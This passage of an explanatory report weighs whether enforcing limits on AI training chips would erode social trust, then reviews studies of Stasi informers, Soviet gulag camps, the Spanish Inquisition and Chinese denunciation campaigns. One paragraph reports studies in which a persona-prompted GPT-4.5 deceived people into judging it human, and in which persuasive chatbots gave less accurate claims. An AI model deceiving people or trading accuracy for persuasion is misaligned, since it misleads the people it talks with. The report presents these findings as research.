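Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on Plan A, answered such critics the same month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He separates the direct costs of a rule from its side effects. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from enjoying the drug, but its side effects have included no-knock police raids and drug cartels. He expects the rules on chips to work more like those on prescription drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers register with the government and submit to inspection, pharmacies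 prove that they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors in the state can open. Doctors and patients lose time to paperwork and sometimes face shortages, but few people outside the industry notice. He estimates that Plan A would raise chipmaking's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile.

His critics can use this comparison too. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 puts cocaine and Adderall in the same schedule. The law led to paperwork where a few licensed factories supplied the market, and to raids and searches where many individuals could smuggle or sell the product. The chip industry now looks like the first case, but it would look more like the second if useful AI hardware became as common and easy to hide as a packet of cocaine.

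Alexander's newer evidence is that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and that it used specialised AI chips. Plan A's designers estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. These figures weaken the reader's objection about the internet for the next few years, but they do not answer it for a ban lasting decades. For that case, Plan A would have governments tax consumer hardware, or require manufacturers to redesign ordinary chips so that they could not train AI, if production were heading for about twice its current level. Without an economic explosion caused by AI, this would happen in the mid-2030s.

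Alexander also thinks the critics are inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, make sure those customers did the same with their own customers, and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips would go. He saw no protest from the people who later called Plan A a threat to freedom. Banks already examine ordinary payments for links to countries under sanctions. These examples show that the critics object selectively, but they are weak evidence that the surveillance is harmless, since existing systems may also have reduced trust.

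Supporters most often compare AI chips to nuclear material. Governments have controlled uranium, along with chemical and biological weapons, for decades without creating a world dictatorship. But uranium has few uses, and an inspector can follow it from the mine to the reactor without monitoring the households that use the electricity. The owner of an AI chip can use it for medical research, customer service, private conversation or training a forbidden model, and the inspector has to find out which. An adviser to the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there was probably none. The adviser still supports export controls and customer checks, but thinks stricter regimes pose a greater risk to freedom.

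Nuclear power is a more helpful precedent. No reactor that an American company began building after 1978 entered service until 2023, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. In the early 1970s, experts expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share stopped at about a fifth, and the authorities achieved this without watching the public. Investors and engineers moved to other work, which slowed progress further. The same could happen to AI under a ban, and Barnett's cost curves would then flatten. But AI may be harder to restrict than nuclear power, because people could develop it at home and copy it to another country within hours.

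Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies to Naam that it is unreasonable to equate limits on computing with the worst governments in history. He does not endorse Plan A as written, and he accepts that its costs would be real, especially if parts of it went wrong. He thinks most people who see any control of compute as authoritarian also doubt that superintelligence is coming, and that they should argue about that doubt. He quotes a similar observation from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would move towards Plan A if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030, but he does not know which is true. The disagreement about AI's future affects how much damage to trust a person will accept, but not how much damage enforcement would do.

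### What unrestricted AI would do to trust

Supporters of restrictions add that there would be surveillance without them too. Governments and companies already hold huge amounts of data about people, and much of it has been harmless in practice because nobody had time to read it. The US Supreme Court called this protection "practical obscurity" in a 1989 case about FBI criminal records. An episode of the podcast Complex Systems, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, applies the idea to the reports that banks file with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, to intercepted foreign communications and to the personal data that brokers sell to government agencies. American financial firms file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can study closely, but AI could study every one.

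Kobe Yank-Jacobs, writing in The Argument in March 2026, borrows Zoë Hitzig's distinction between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which works out their intentions from what they say, think and feel. Yank-Jacobs argues that governments have so far collected more information than they could interpret, and that AI removes this limit. Recent models can work out where someone took a photograph from the picture alone, and can infer illnesses from a person's tone of voice. Interpretation could also become much cheaper. If AI prices fall tenfold a year, as Hanson estimates, a system for reading a whole country's messages that costs 30 billion dollars in 2026 would cost 30 million in 2029.

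Governments want these abilities. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department made a deal with OpenAI instead. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), calls harm to democracy one of the most important risks of AI and says people don't discuss it enough. Companies also watch their own users. Alexander recalls that OpenAI banned an account over violent posts months before the account's owner killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it.

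Easy deception could harm social trust more directly, since it gives people a reason to doubt strangers. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI model at the same time and then guessed which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. In experiments on political persuasion with almost 77,000 people, also reported in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques which made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

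These studies show that deception has become easy, but neither measured whether people trust strangers less as a result. Nobody has yet measured the effect of AI on trust the way Lichter and colleagues measured the effect of informers. The claim that unrestricted AI would damage trust rests on a plausible mechanism and good evidence about what the technology can do, and the claim that AI enforcement would damage trust has roughly the same support.

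But a control regime could use the same tools. Bostrom's freedom tags depend on AI to interpret the recordings, and a government that had installed monitoring equipment in every data centre would have more data to analyse. Limits on training also leave existing models in place, and these can already transcribe calls and summarise messages, so stopping the development of new models would not restore practical obscurity. The danger from AI surveillance is a reason to restrict what governments and companies do with AI. It supports limits on training only so far as more capable systems would make surveillance much worse.

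Concentrated power is the stronger part of the comparison. Alexander argues that an unrestricted race would probably put one company, or one company and its government, far ahead of everybody else, and ordinary people would have little say. Plan A would slow the leaders and require them to publish their research. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. If this worked, citizens would depend less on the good behaviour of a single organisation, although two governments would gain the power to switch off everyone's chips.

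### The harm depends on design

Researchers who work on privacy-preserving verification accept parts of both arguments. They assume that monitoring does harm through particular features, such as reading the content of people's work, recording their names or letting one agency keep everything. An inspector enforcing a compute limit needs few of these, because the inspector must learn whether a training run exceeded the limit but not what customers asked a chatbot. If engineers can build equipment that reveals only whether a run exceeded the limit, two governments could enforce the same limit with very different effects on their citizens, depending on whether they use it.

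Shavit's 2023 design had this aim, as does Cankaya's plan for verification between rival states. Buterin applies similar reasoning to power, and thinks critics overlook how much "pause buttons" differ. A switch that lets a government cut off people it dislikes while exempting itself would concentrate power. Under Plan A, by contrast, a government that shut down its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, which gives each side a reason to hold back.

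The sharpest criticism of this position concerns Plan A's protection for private conversations. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), points out that the plan would place optical taps in data centres, through which governments could read AI traffic as plain text. Its designers want some services to retain no data, but the critic thinks this would cover very little. By the critic's account, the plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no data, 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and 100 billion with no such guarantee, so only about one millionth of the total would be fully private. The plan would also stop developers from training new open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so anyone who wanted the best AI would have to use a machine that governments could tap. If most business, engineering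 and politics comes to depend on AI advice, those governments could observe nearly everything that mattered.

The critic's other objection applies to any safeguard. Plan A has elaborate mechanisms to stop either country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make either respect privacy. The critic calls privacy "a completely detachable part of the plan". A commenter generalised this, arguing that for any plan that limits AI without concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives more power to the organisations running it, and that those organisations would always prefer the second plan.

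A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every realistic alternative except a complete shutdown of AI development. Without a deal, there would be fewer leading companies in fewer countries, and the public would know much less about how companies train their models. The member also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed open-weight models and kept far more conversations private. The possibility that governments will drop the safeguards counts against other plans as well. The group also rejects the accusation that it wants a world authority. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, addressed to a Google DeepMind employee, says that the proposed deal creates no global central planner.

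Much of the technology does not exist yet. Dave Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan requires declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. According to the project's own assessment, work on physical inspection, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also notes that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's promise not to use inspections for espionage. If governments needed enforcement before methods that protect privacy were ready, they would have to use cruder ones, such as reading records and questioning staff.

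### Where the views part

Four disagreements separate these positions, and evidence bears on all of them.

Barnett's argument assumes that surveillance itself causes lasting distrust. Yet the regimes he has in mind also imprisoned their opponents, censored the press and ran the economy, so any of these may have caused the distrust there. Alexander's examples point the other way, since millions of people live with monitored bank accounts and prescriptions and few would call it terror. Neither compares places that differed in surveillance but were otherwise alike.

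**Whether findings from dictatorships transfer.** Supporters of compute limits conclude that the comparison with East Berlin's secret police fails, because inspectors at a data centre in Oregon would work under courts, elections and a free press. But MIRI's proposed treaty would rely partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and one of its two leading enforcers would be China, which has no independent courts, free elections or free press. A worldwide agreement might therefore affect trust differently in dictatorships and democracies.

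Monitoring that starts narrow can spread in two ways. Hanson and Barnett expect technology to force it to expand, because cheaper training will let more people do what is forbidden. Naam fears that officials will find new uses for powers they already hold. Researchers can check the first concern by tracking the price of training and the size of decentralised runs from year to year. For the second, they can study the history of agencies that received limited powers and kept, lost or enlarged them.

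Safeguards work only if two things hold. The equipment has to reveal no more than its designers intended, which engineers can test by attacking it. Governments also have to keep using that equipment after a war, a terrorist attack or a change of leader, and no laboratory test can establish that they will. Even if cryptography stops a curious official from reading a customer's conversations, a legislature could still order the company to install something else.

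## What Stasi informers did to trust in East Germany

Matthew Barnett's comparison of East and West Germany could not separate the effect of the secret police from the effects of the states' other differences. A comparison within East Germany avoids much of this problem, because the same party ran the schools and the economy everywhere, while some counties had more than eight times as many informers per head as others. Several groups of economists have used surviving Stasi records to study whether people who lived among more informers became less trusting. They agree that the surveillance still had effects decades later, but disagree about whether it lowered trust.

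### A secret police that worked through acquaintances

The East German government founded the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in February 1950 and expanded it after nationwide strikes and demonstrations in June 1953. Over time the Stasi relied less on trials and more on what historians call silent methods, which depended on informers. Lichter and colleagues estimate that in the 1980s it had about 85,000 staff (0.5 per cent of the population) and 142,000 informers (0.84 per cent).

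*The Legacy of Surveillance* (Jacob and Tyrell, 2010) gives larger figures for the last years of the regime: 91,015 staff and 173,081 informers. The informer total includes 33,354 people who supported the Stasi openly and seldom spied on anyone. Without them, the total is 139,727, close to the other estimate. About 30,000 of these lent their flats for secret meetings or supplied cover addresses and telephones. The remaining 109,000 or so did the spying.

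Stasi informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and friends, met a Stasi officer regularly and passed on what they had heard. They were useful only as long as friends and colleagues kept confiding in them. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away. Some agreed out of conviction and others for help with their careers, and officers rarely had to force anyone.

Informers' reports could put people in prison, but many of the consequences looked like ordinary bad luck. A student failed to get a university place, or an employee missed a promotion or lost a job. Relatives of suspected dissidents often ran into trouble too. Officers also spread rumours that mixed truth and invention to ruin people's reputations. A 1976 directive, quoted in Nicolás Malfetano's lecture slides, listed the "engendering of mistrust and mutual suspicion within groups" among its methods,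 so the distrust was partly deliberate. The law also encouraged distrust, since according to Jacob and Tyrell a person who failed to denounce a fellow citizen could face up to five years in prison.

People knew that informers existed but not who they were. Historians report that most citizens dealt with the Stasi directly several times in their lives, and one East German compared its presence to a scratchy T-shirt.

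### Neighbouring counties on either side of a border

Protesters occupied Stasi offices before officers could destroy all the files, and archivists have since pieced together many of the shredded ones. As a result, researchers know how many informers worked in about 92 per cent of East Germany's counties at some point in the 1980s. Lichter and colleagues count only the informers who did the spying. Counties averaged 38 of them per 10,000 people, with a range of 12 to 103 and a standard deviation of 14. At that average, a county of typical size, with about 68,000 people, had roughly 260 informers. A county of the same size one standard deviation above the average had about 95 more.

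The economists' data on trust come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that interviews the same households every year. It reached East Germany in June 1990, four months before reunification, so the economists could assign people to the county where they had lived in 1989 and keep following them when they moved.

In a simple comparison, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting, by 0.066 standard deviations for each standard deviation of informer density. But the Stasi had more informers per head in small rural counties with little industry, so this largely compares rural people with urban people. Officers may also have recruited more heavily where people trusted each other, which would hide any harm the informers did.

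Lichter and colleagues deal with this by using the independence of the Stasi's district offices. In 1952 the government replaced the old states with districts, eventually fifteen of them. The districts could not make law, but the Stasi office in each one chose its own methods and directed the county offices below it. The Magdeburg district had 8 per cent of the population but accounted for 17 per cent of the telephone conversations the Stasi tapped. Historians can't say for certain why the Cottbus district had so many informers, and suggest its officers may simply have been zealous. Differences between districts explain more than a quarter of the variation in informer density between counties.

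The natural experiment uses neighbouring counties that belonged to different districts, such as Hoyerswerda in the Cottbus district and Bautzen in the Dresden district. Lichter and colleagues pair each county with the neighbour across the district border with which it shares the longest boundary, and compare people only within these pairs. They exclude East Berlin, which was both a county and a district. The result is 51 pairs made up of 78 counties.

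Officials might have drawn the borders around places that already differed. Planners wanted each district to have a balanced economy and certain industries to cluster together, but they drew the borders in a hurry and made changes at the last minute. Lichter and colleagues checked 19 characteristics, including population, industry, the 1953 protests, and votes for the Nazi and Communist parties in 1933, and found no significant differences within the pairs between the more and the less heavily watched county. With so few pairs, however, this check could easily miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and the effect on trust that they report is only about 0.1. They can adjust for the characteristics they measured, but an unmeasured difference of 0.3 would be enough to create or hide the effect.

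### Using the rest of the district as an instrument

Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border differed in informer density by 0.149 percentage points on average, but neighbours within the same district also differed by 0.121. Most of the gap between paired counties therefore probably came from local circumstances, such as an important factory or an outspoken parish, and these may also have affected trust, which makes the comparison less reliable.

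Lichter and colleagues therefore add an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the cause under study and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument is the average informer density in the other counties of the same district. For Hoyerswerda, they use the average of the other counties in Cottbus to predict the density Hoyerswerda would have had if it had followed the rest of its district. They do the same for Bautzen, then relate trust in the two counties to the predicted densities instead of the actual ones. A factory that attracted extra informers to Hoyerswerda would raise the actual density but not the predicted one, so it would no longer distort the result.

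The instrument does not help if the districts differed in something else that shaped trust. The central government set most policy, but at least one policy varied by area. In 1972 the regime agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, and it lifted restrictions more in some areas than in others. Stegmann (2018) found that the areas with fewer restrictions received more visits and saw more protest during the transition to democracy. When Lichter and colleagues control for this policy, their estimate for trust barely changes, from −0.098 to −0.094.

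The instrument also has to predict local informer density well. Economists measure this with an F-statistic and have long treated 10 as the minimum. It is 12 for trust and between 14 and 21 for the other main outcomes, which is adequate by the old rule but not by newer ones. In 2022 David Lee and colleagues showed that the usual test of significance is fully reliable only when the F-statistic exceeds about 105. Relating people's trust directly to informer density in the rest of their district avoids this problem. The estimate is then −0.094, and by the standard calculation chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about 2% of the time. The instrument's moderate strength therefore casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its existence.

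### How much difference more informers made

The table shows how each step changes the results. Each figure is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, for one standard deviation more informers.

| Outcome | All counties | Pairs across district borders | Pairs, adjusted for county characteristics | Pairs, adjusted, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | +0.066 | −0.040 | −0.091 | −0.098 |
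| Reciprocity | −0.067 | −0.109 | −0.085 | −0.183 |
| Intention to vote | −0.009 | −0.067 | −0.087 | −0.109 |
| Political interest | −0.091 | −0.120 | −0.179 | −0.261 |
| Political engagement | +0.051 | −0.066 | −0.096 | −0.181 |

Interviewers in 2003 and 2008 asked East Germans whether it is better to be careful with strangers before trusting them. Only 12 per cent disagreed, and Lichter and colleagues count them as trusting. A fall in trust of 0.098 standard deviations would reduce that share by about three percentage points, to 9 per cent. This is a small change for the population as a whole, but about a quarter of the people who trusted strangers would no longer do so.

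The reciprocity score, which combines six questions about returning favours and avenging wrongs, falls by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. This means people were less inclined to return kindness, more inclined to retaliate, or both. The share who intended to vote falls by 4.5 percentage points from an average of 79 per cent. Political engagement, which covers taking part in parties, local government and citizens' initiatives, falls by roughly nine points from 38 per cent.

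In their abstract, Lichter and colleagues describe these results as lower interpersonal and institutional trust. However, their evidence about institutions consists of civic participation and interest in politics, and they did not ask how much confidence people had in courts or the government. People can choose not to vote because they are bored or disappointed about unemployment. Lichter and colleagues also thought beforehand that surveillance might raise turnout, because its victims would want to stop the socialists from returning to power.

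The economic effects were also negative. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers lowered monthly pay by about 84 euros among people in work, raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points (the average was 10 per cent) and cut the chance of being self-employed by 1.6 points (the average was 5 per cent). It also reduced schooling by 0.28 years.

These figures come from the August 2019 working paper. Lichter and colleagues published the article in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, online in April 2020 and in print a year later. The published abstract has the same conclusions, and Malfetano's slides on the journal version list the same estimates for all eight main outcomes and the same figure of 84 euros.

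### How well the finding on trust holds up

Trust in strangers is the outcome that matters most for the debate about AI enforcement, but the finding on it is among the least secure in the study. The estimate turns negative only when the economists compare neighbouring counties across borders, and it becomes statistically significant only when they also adjust for county characteristics, which more than doubles it. If the paired counties were as alike as the method assumes, the adjustment should make little difference. The economists argue that the change of sign shows how misleading simple correlations are in this case, and they suggest that the Stasi sent more informers to places with more civic spirit and economic promise. Their figures support this only in part, since the heavily watched counties had less unemployment in 1933 but also less industry.

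The trust estimate also relies on few answers. Some counties belong to more than one pair, so their residents count more than once. When Lichter and colleagues included each county only once, about 1,200 answers to the trust question remained. If 12 per cent of those were trusting, the result depends on roughly 140 trusting answers. The instrument is much stronger in this version, with an F-statistic of 94, but the estimated effect on trust shrinks to −0.058. The estimate is −0.065 without the survey's weights, −0.070 after adjusting for distance from West Germany and −0.137 when the count includes the informers who provided flats and addresses. It is negative in all these versions, which is reassuring, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from half to one and a half times the headline figure.

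Because district offices set the policy, there are only 14 independent cases, however many people answered the survey. Two additional tests don't depend on the usual assumptions about large samples. The first shuffled the answers at random 2,999 times. The shuffled data gave an effect as large as the real one in 10 per cent of the shuffles for trust, 7 per cent for the intention to vote and almost none for political interest. In the second, a simulation designed for small numbers of districts, chance alone would produce an effect as large as the real one about 1 per cent of the time for trust and 17 per cent of the time for the intention to vote.

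The result for political interest is the most robust. The estimate is negative even in the crude comparison of all counties, stays between −0.16 and −0.31 in every variation, and passes both extra tests. The result for reciprocity is also robust. The evidence that informers made East Germans withdraw from politics and become less cooperative is therefore stronger than the evidence that informers made them more suspicious of strangers.

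### Whether the effect faded

Turnout was lower in more heavily watched counties as early as the elections of March and December 1990. Citizens gained the right to read their files only in 1992, so this early effect came from living under the Stasi, not from learning afterwards who had informed. By the 2009 election the gap had shrunk by nearly half, from 0.193 to 0.109 standard deviations. Part of this narrowing may reflect migration, because the figures measure turnout by county and many people had moved in or out.

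The survey follows people instead of places, and it loses some of them to retirement or death. By 2005 fewer than half of the original respondents remained. To deal with this, Lichter and colleagues either leave out the last years or pool 2002 to 2010. Either way, the effects on political interest and engagement weaken somewhat in the 2000s, though it is hard to tell how much of this is real recovery. The effect on trust shows no sign of recovery. It was −0.077 in 2003 and −0.116 in 2008, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap in local wages grew from 0.042 standard deviations in 1992 to 0.121 in 2010.

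The study also included the respondents' children, born from 1974 onwards, to see whether the damage had passed to the next generation. Most of them had spent at least part of their childhood in East Germany. The estimated effect on their trust is −0.062, which is smaller than the −0.094 for people born between 1960 and 1973 and too imprecise to rule out zero. But the effect is smaller still, at −0.036, for people born between 1945 and 1959, who had spent their whole working lives under the Stasi, so exposure alone doesn't explain the pattern. The children were as reluctant to take part in politics as their parents. Too few people born after 1989 had answered the questions for the study to cover a generation with no experience of the regime.

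### Other studies of the same informers

Jacob and Tyrell made the first statistical study of the subject, using East Germany's districts instead of its counties. They found that one standard deviation more informers was associated with 0.6 percentage points lower turnout, 10 per cent less involvement in organisations and 50 per cent fewer organ donations after death. Turnout and organ donations don't depend on what people tell an interviewer. But the comparison covers at most fifteen regions, and there were generally more informers in the north than in the industrial south, so any other difference between north and south could produce the same pattern. The practices of a few hospitals could also strongly affect the organ donation figure.

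In 2015 Friehe, Pannenberg and Wedow also linked informer density to harmful effects on personality. Lichter and colleagues object that this work, like Jacob and Tyrell's, does not account for how the Stasi chose where to recruit. When they applied their own method to the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, only agreeableness changed, falling by 0.275 standard deviations. Agreeableness in this survey includes trust and altruism, so the result gives some support to the finding on trust.

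The closest thing to an independent check on that finding is *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022), which uses the same survey, informer figures for 203 of the 209 county offices and a similar comparison along district borders. The paper seeks to explain why East Germans from heavily watched counties are cautious with money. For each additional standard deviation of informer density, people were 3.6 percentage points more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, almost the only kind available under communism, and 3.2 points less likely to have a loan other than a mortgage.

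D’Acunto and colleagues attribute this caution to conformity that people learned under surveillance and kept afterward. Respondents from heavily watched counties were less impulsive and less inquisitive, and more often felt that other people controlled their lives. They held more mainstream political views and worried more about immigration and the euro. They were less likely to say they were gay, and they went to church less even though they were no less religious. All these habits would have been prudent under the regime.

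D'Acunto and colleagues also tested four other explanations, including that informers had destroyed trust. They found no relationship between informer density and trust, education, wealth or willingness to take risks. This contradicts the findings of Lichter and colleagues on trust and education, although the two teams used nearly the same records. Their samples differ, since D'Acunto and colleagues looked only at heads of households, and they examined trust as a side question. A sample of this kind could easily miss a true effect of 0.06 to 0.1 standard deviations.

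The two studies also disagree about politics and migration. D'Acunto and colleagues found more mainstream views in heavily watched counties, while Lichter and colleagues found slightly more support for the political extremes, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. D'Acunto and colleagues report that people from these counties were less likely to leave the East after 1989. An earlier version of the other study, by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016), reported larger out-migration from them, but the 2019 version, which follows individuals, finds no significant effect on the decision to move. By then, Lichter and colleagues had substantially revised their first version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015). They have deposited replication files for the published article, so others can examine how much the results depend on such choices.

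Conformity may account for part of the measured loss of trust. Almost nine in ten East Germans agreed that it is better to be careful with strangers, so people who had learned to give the expected answer would agree too, and the survey can't separate them from people who actually distrust strangers.

### Informers, punishment and fear

All these studies use informer density as a proxy for everything the Stasi did. District offices that recruited more informers probably also ruined more careers, spread more rumours and frightened more people. Lichter and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate covers the Stasi's work as a whole. The lesson for other kinds of surveillance, however, depends heavily on which part did the damage. Monitoring without informers might be fairly harmless if the damage came from betrayal by friends. But if it came from the punishments, even an open inspection system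 could harm trust if officials used its findings to destroy people's livelihoods.

The number of political arrests in each county, taken from prison records for 1984 to 1988, had little connection with informer density. Adjusting for these arrests changes the estimated effect on trust only from −0.098 to −0.089, so differences in imprisonment don't explain the result. Adjusting for the share of local officials and managers who belonged to the ruling party, a rough measure of indoctrination, changes the estimate just as little.

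Lichter and colleagues have no such records for quieter penalties, such as university places or promotions lost because of an informer's report. Nobody knows how many people lost in each county, and this gap matters because the study finds a large effect on schooling. Lichter and colleagues argue that lost trust explains the shorter education more than exclusion does. The effect is largest for people born between 1960 and 1973, who were young enough to catch up after reunification if exclusion had been the only obstacle. But this group was between 16 and 29 in 1989, the age at which the Stasi could keep them out of university, and a 29-year-old with a family might not have gone back to study. The effect on schooling also nearly disappears once the study adjusts for trust and political participation. Lichter and colleagues accept that this step is less rigorous, and losing an education could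 itself have made people less trusting.

Fear is even harder to isolate, and the evidence for it comes from after the regime's fall. D'Acunto and colleagues found in a 2018 questionnaire that people from more heavily watched counties were considerably more likely to say that someone had denounced them. Lichter and colleagues found that districts with more informers later had more requests to read Stasi files. People therefore seem to have noticed the difference in surveillance, or at least remembered it that way, but these findings do not show whether they lost trust because they felt watched or because something happened to them.

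Comparing heavier with lighter surveillance also misses the fear that was common to both. Everyone knew that the Stasi existed, and any effect of that knowledge on trust was much the same on both sides of each district border, so the total harm could be larger than the estimates suggest. Lichter and colleagues estimate what would have happened without the Stasi by assuming that the effect continues in a straight line down to zero informers, far outside the range of the counties they observed. On that assumption, the Stasi could account for up to half of the income gap between East and West Germany. Jacob and Tyrell, using district data, put its share at 7 per cent.

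## How long distrust lasts after other repressive regimes

Economists have followed East Germans for only about two decades after the Stasi's end, which is too short to learn whether distrust can outlive the people who acquired it. Studies of other regimes cover longer periods, including several centuries in Spain's case. Some also separate forms of repression that occurred together in East Germany. Informers worked all over the Soviet Union, for example, but only some towns had a labour camp nearby. However, more happens to a place over a longer period, so it is harder to show that repression caused the distrust.

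### Living near Stalin's labour camps

About 20 million people spent time in the gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps that peaked under Joseph Stalin and mostly closed within a few years of his death in 1953. The authorities sent people there for alleged sabotage, anti-Soviet remarks, minor mistakes at work or failing to report somebody else. *Stalin and the origins of mistrust* (Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko, 2022) examines whether people who live near the old camps still trust others less. The economists located 474 camps and calculated how far each of 16,415 people surveyed in 2015 and 2016, in ten former Soviet countries and Mongolia, lived from the nearest one. One respondent in eight lived within ten kilometres. The economists compared them with others in the same country, adjusting for characteristics such as age, religion and distance from a pre-1917 railway station.

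The table shows the adjusted results as the same economists summarised them in Brookings' *Past political repression creates long-lasting mistrust*.

| Answer | Within 10 km of a former camp | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Completely distrusts most people | 17% | 14% |
| Somewhat distrusts most people | 25% | 22% |
| Voted in the last election | 73% | 77% |
| Sees friends or relatives at least monthly | 75% | 79% |
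| Belongs to a political party | 3% | 6% |

On the survey's five-point scale, trust was 0.11 points lower near the camps, against an average of 2.89. Answers on such scales usually have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the gap is probably close to 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the Stasi estimate. The gap fades beyond about 50 kilometres. People near the camps were no less likely than others to join a civic group, sign a petition or go on strike.

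Their distrust centred on neighbours. They were about seven percentage points more likely to say that a neighbour who found their wallet would certainly not return it. But they trusted relatives, foreigners and people they were meeting for the first time as much as other people did. Some of them may have been thinking of their neighbours when they answered the question about "most people", as many Chinese respondents apparently do. The result is clearer evidence of suspicion within communities than of a general distrust of strangers.

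They also had less confidence in the police, the courts, parliament, the army and local government, but no less in banks, charities, trade unions and religious bodies. The police and courts had carried out Stalin's arrests, while the last four either did not exist then or had no part in the terror.

Part of the gap in trust may come from residents' fear of the prisoners rather than of the state. Between a quarter and a third of inmates were ordinary criminals, and the 1953 amnesty released about 1.5 million people, many of whom had no ticket home and no permit to live elsewhere. The effect was also weaker and statistically uncertain near camps that had held women, who commit fewer crimes, although only 552 respondents lived near one. But Nikolova and colleagues reason that fear of crime would have made residents wary of strangers and perhaps more grateful to the police, which does not match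 what they found.

Officials built many camps near cities that were short of labour, and Russian districts that later had camps were more literate before 1917 than other districts. Since literate regions tend to be more trusting, the economists think the camps' true effect is larger than their estimate. There are no surveys from before the camps to confirm this.

The gulag study adds to the East German research by comparing people who lived near a camp with people who lived farther away. A 1935 Communist Party report counted more than 270,000 informers across the Soviet Union, so people in both groups had reason to watch their words. Those near a camp also saw what happened to people whom others had reported. In East Germany, by contrast, differences in imprisonment explained little of the Stasi effect. Together, the two studies suggest that informers and visible punishment can each damage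 trust, by similar and fairly small amounts.

### Denunciation in Spain and China

The Spanish Inquisition, a church court under royal control, relied on people reporting each other. Its officials read out lists of heretical habits in churches, required listeners to report what they knew, and hid accusers' names from the accused. In *The long-run effects of religious persecution* (2021), Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth matched records of more than 67,000 trials held between 1480 and 1820 to Spanish municipalities. They found that places where the Inquisition was more active have lower incomes, less education and less trust today, even after adjusting for how religious and wealthy those places once were. They estimate that Spain's annual output would be about 4 per cent higher if the Inquisition had never existed.

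Nobody alive today faced the Inquisition, so this finding would meet the stricter test of lasting damage. But the same places are poorer and less educated, and poverty can make people less trusting. The trust gap may therefore result from economic decline rather than from suspicion of neighbours passed down through generations.

China's Qing emperors, who were Manchu and doubted the loyalty of Chinese scholars, prosecuted writers for work that seemed subversive, sometimes because of a single phrase in a poem. Judges could punish an author's relatives as well, and some accusations came from personal enemies. The economists Melanie Meng Xue and Mark Koyama studied these "literary inquisitions" between 1660 and 1788. They found that after a prefecture had a case, its number of local charities fell by about 38 per cent relative to prefectures that had none.

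Xue and Koyama measure change within each prefecture, so, unlike in the Spanish study, a permanent difference between suspicious and trusting regions cannot produce the result. But charities are an indirect measure of trust. Founding one made a local notable conspicuous, and a cautious person might have stopped founding them while trusting the neighbours as much as before.

During Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, students denounced teachers, colleagues denounced each other and some children denounced their parents. Liang Bai and Lingwei Wu found in a 2020 study that people in counties where the campaign had been more intense trusted others less decades later. Other research cited by Nikolova and colleagues found that people who grew up in areas with more of this repression were less likely to trust political leaders and more critical of the regime, yet also less likely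 to protest. Much of the denunciation took place at public meetings where crowds humiliated the accused, so the harm apparently doesn't require secrecy, though people did have to fear those they knew.

### Staying away from public life, or fighting back

Surveys show that people across the communist bloc withdrew from organised life. *Associated with the Past?* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2013) found that people in post-communist countries belonged to about 60 per cent fewer kinds of organisation than people elsewhere. The count leaves out trade unions because communist states had made many workers join them. The paper uses 57 surveys from 24 post-communist countries and 100 from 42 others, conducted between 1990 and 2009. Because the wording of the questions changed between rounds, its main tests cover about 124,000 people interviewed in 1990–92 and 1999–2002.

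Much of this gap has little to do with fear. It shrinks to about 40 per cent after adjusting for education, age, national income and church attendance, which communist governments had discouraged, and to about 35 per cent after adjusting for the economic crises of the 1990s. Adjusting for civil liberties made almost no difference. Pop-Eleches and Tucker also tested whether the cause was a habit of relying on close friends while distrusting everyone else. People with this habit joined slightly fewer organisations, but there were too few of them to account for the gap.

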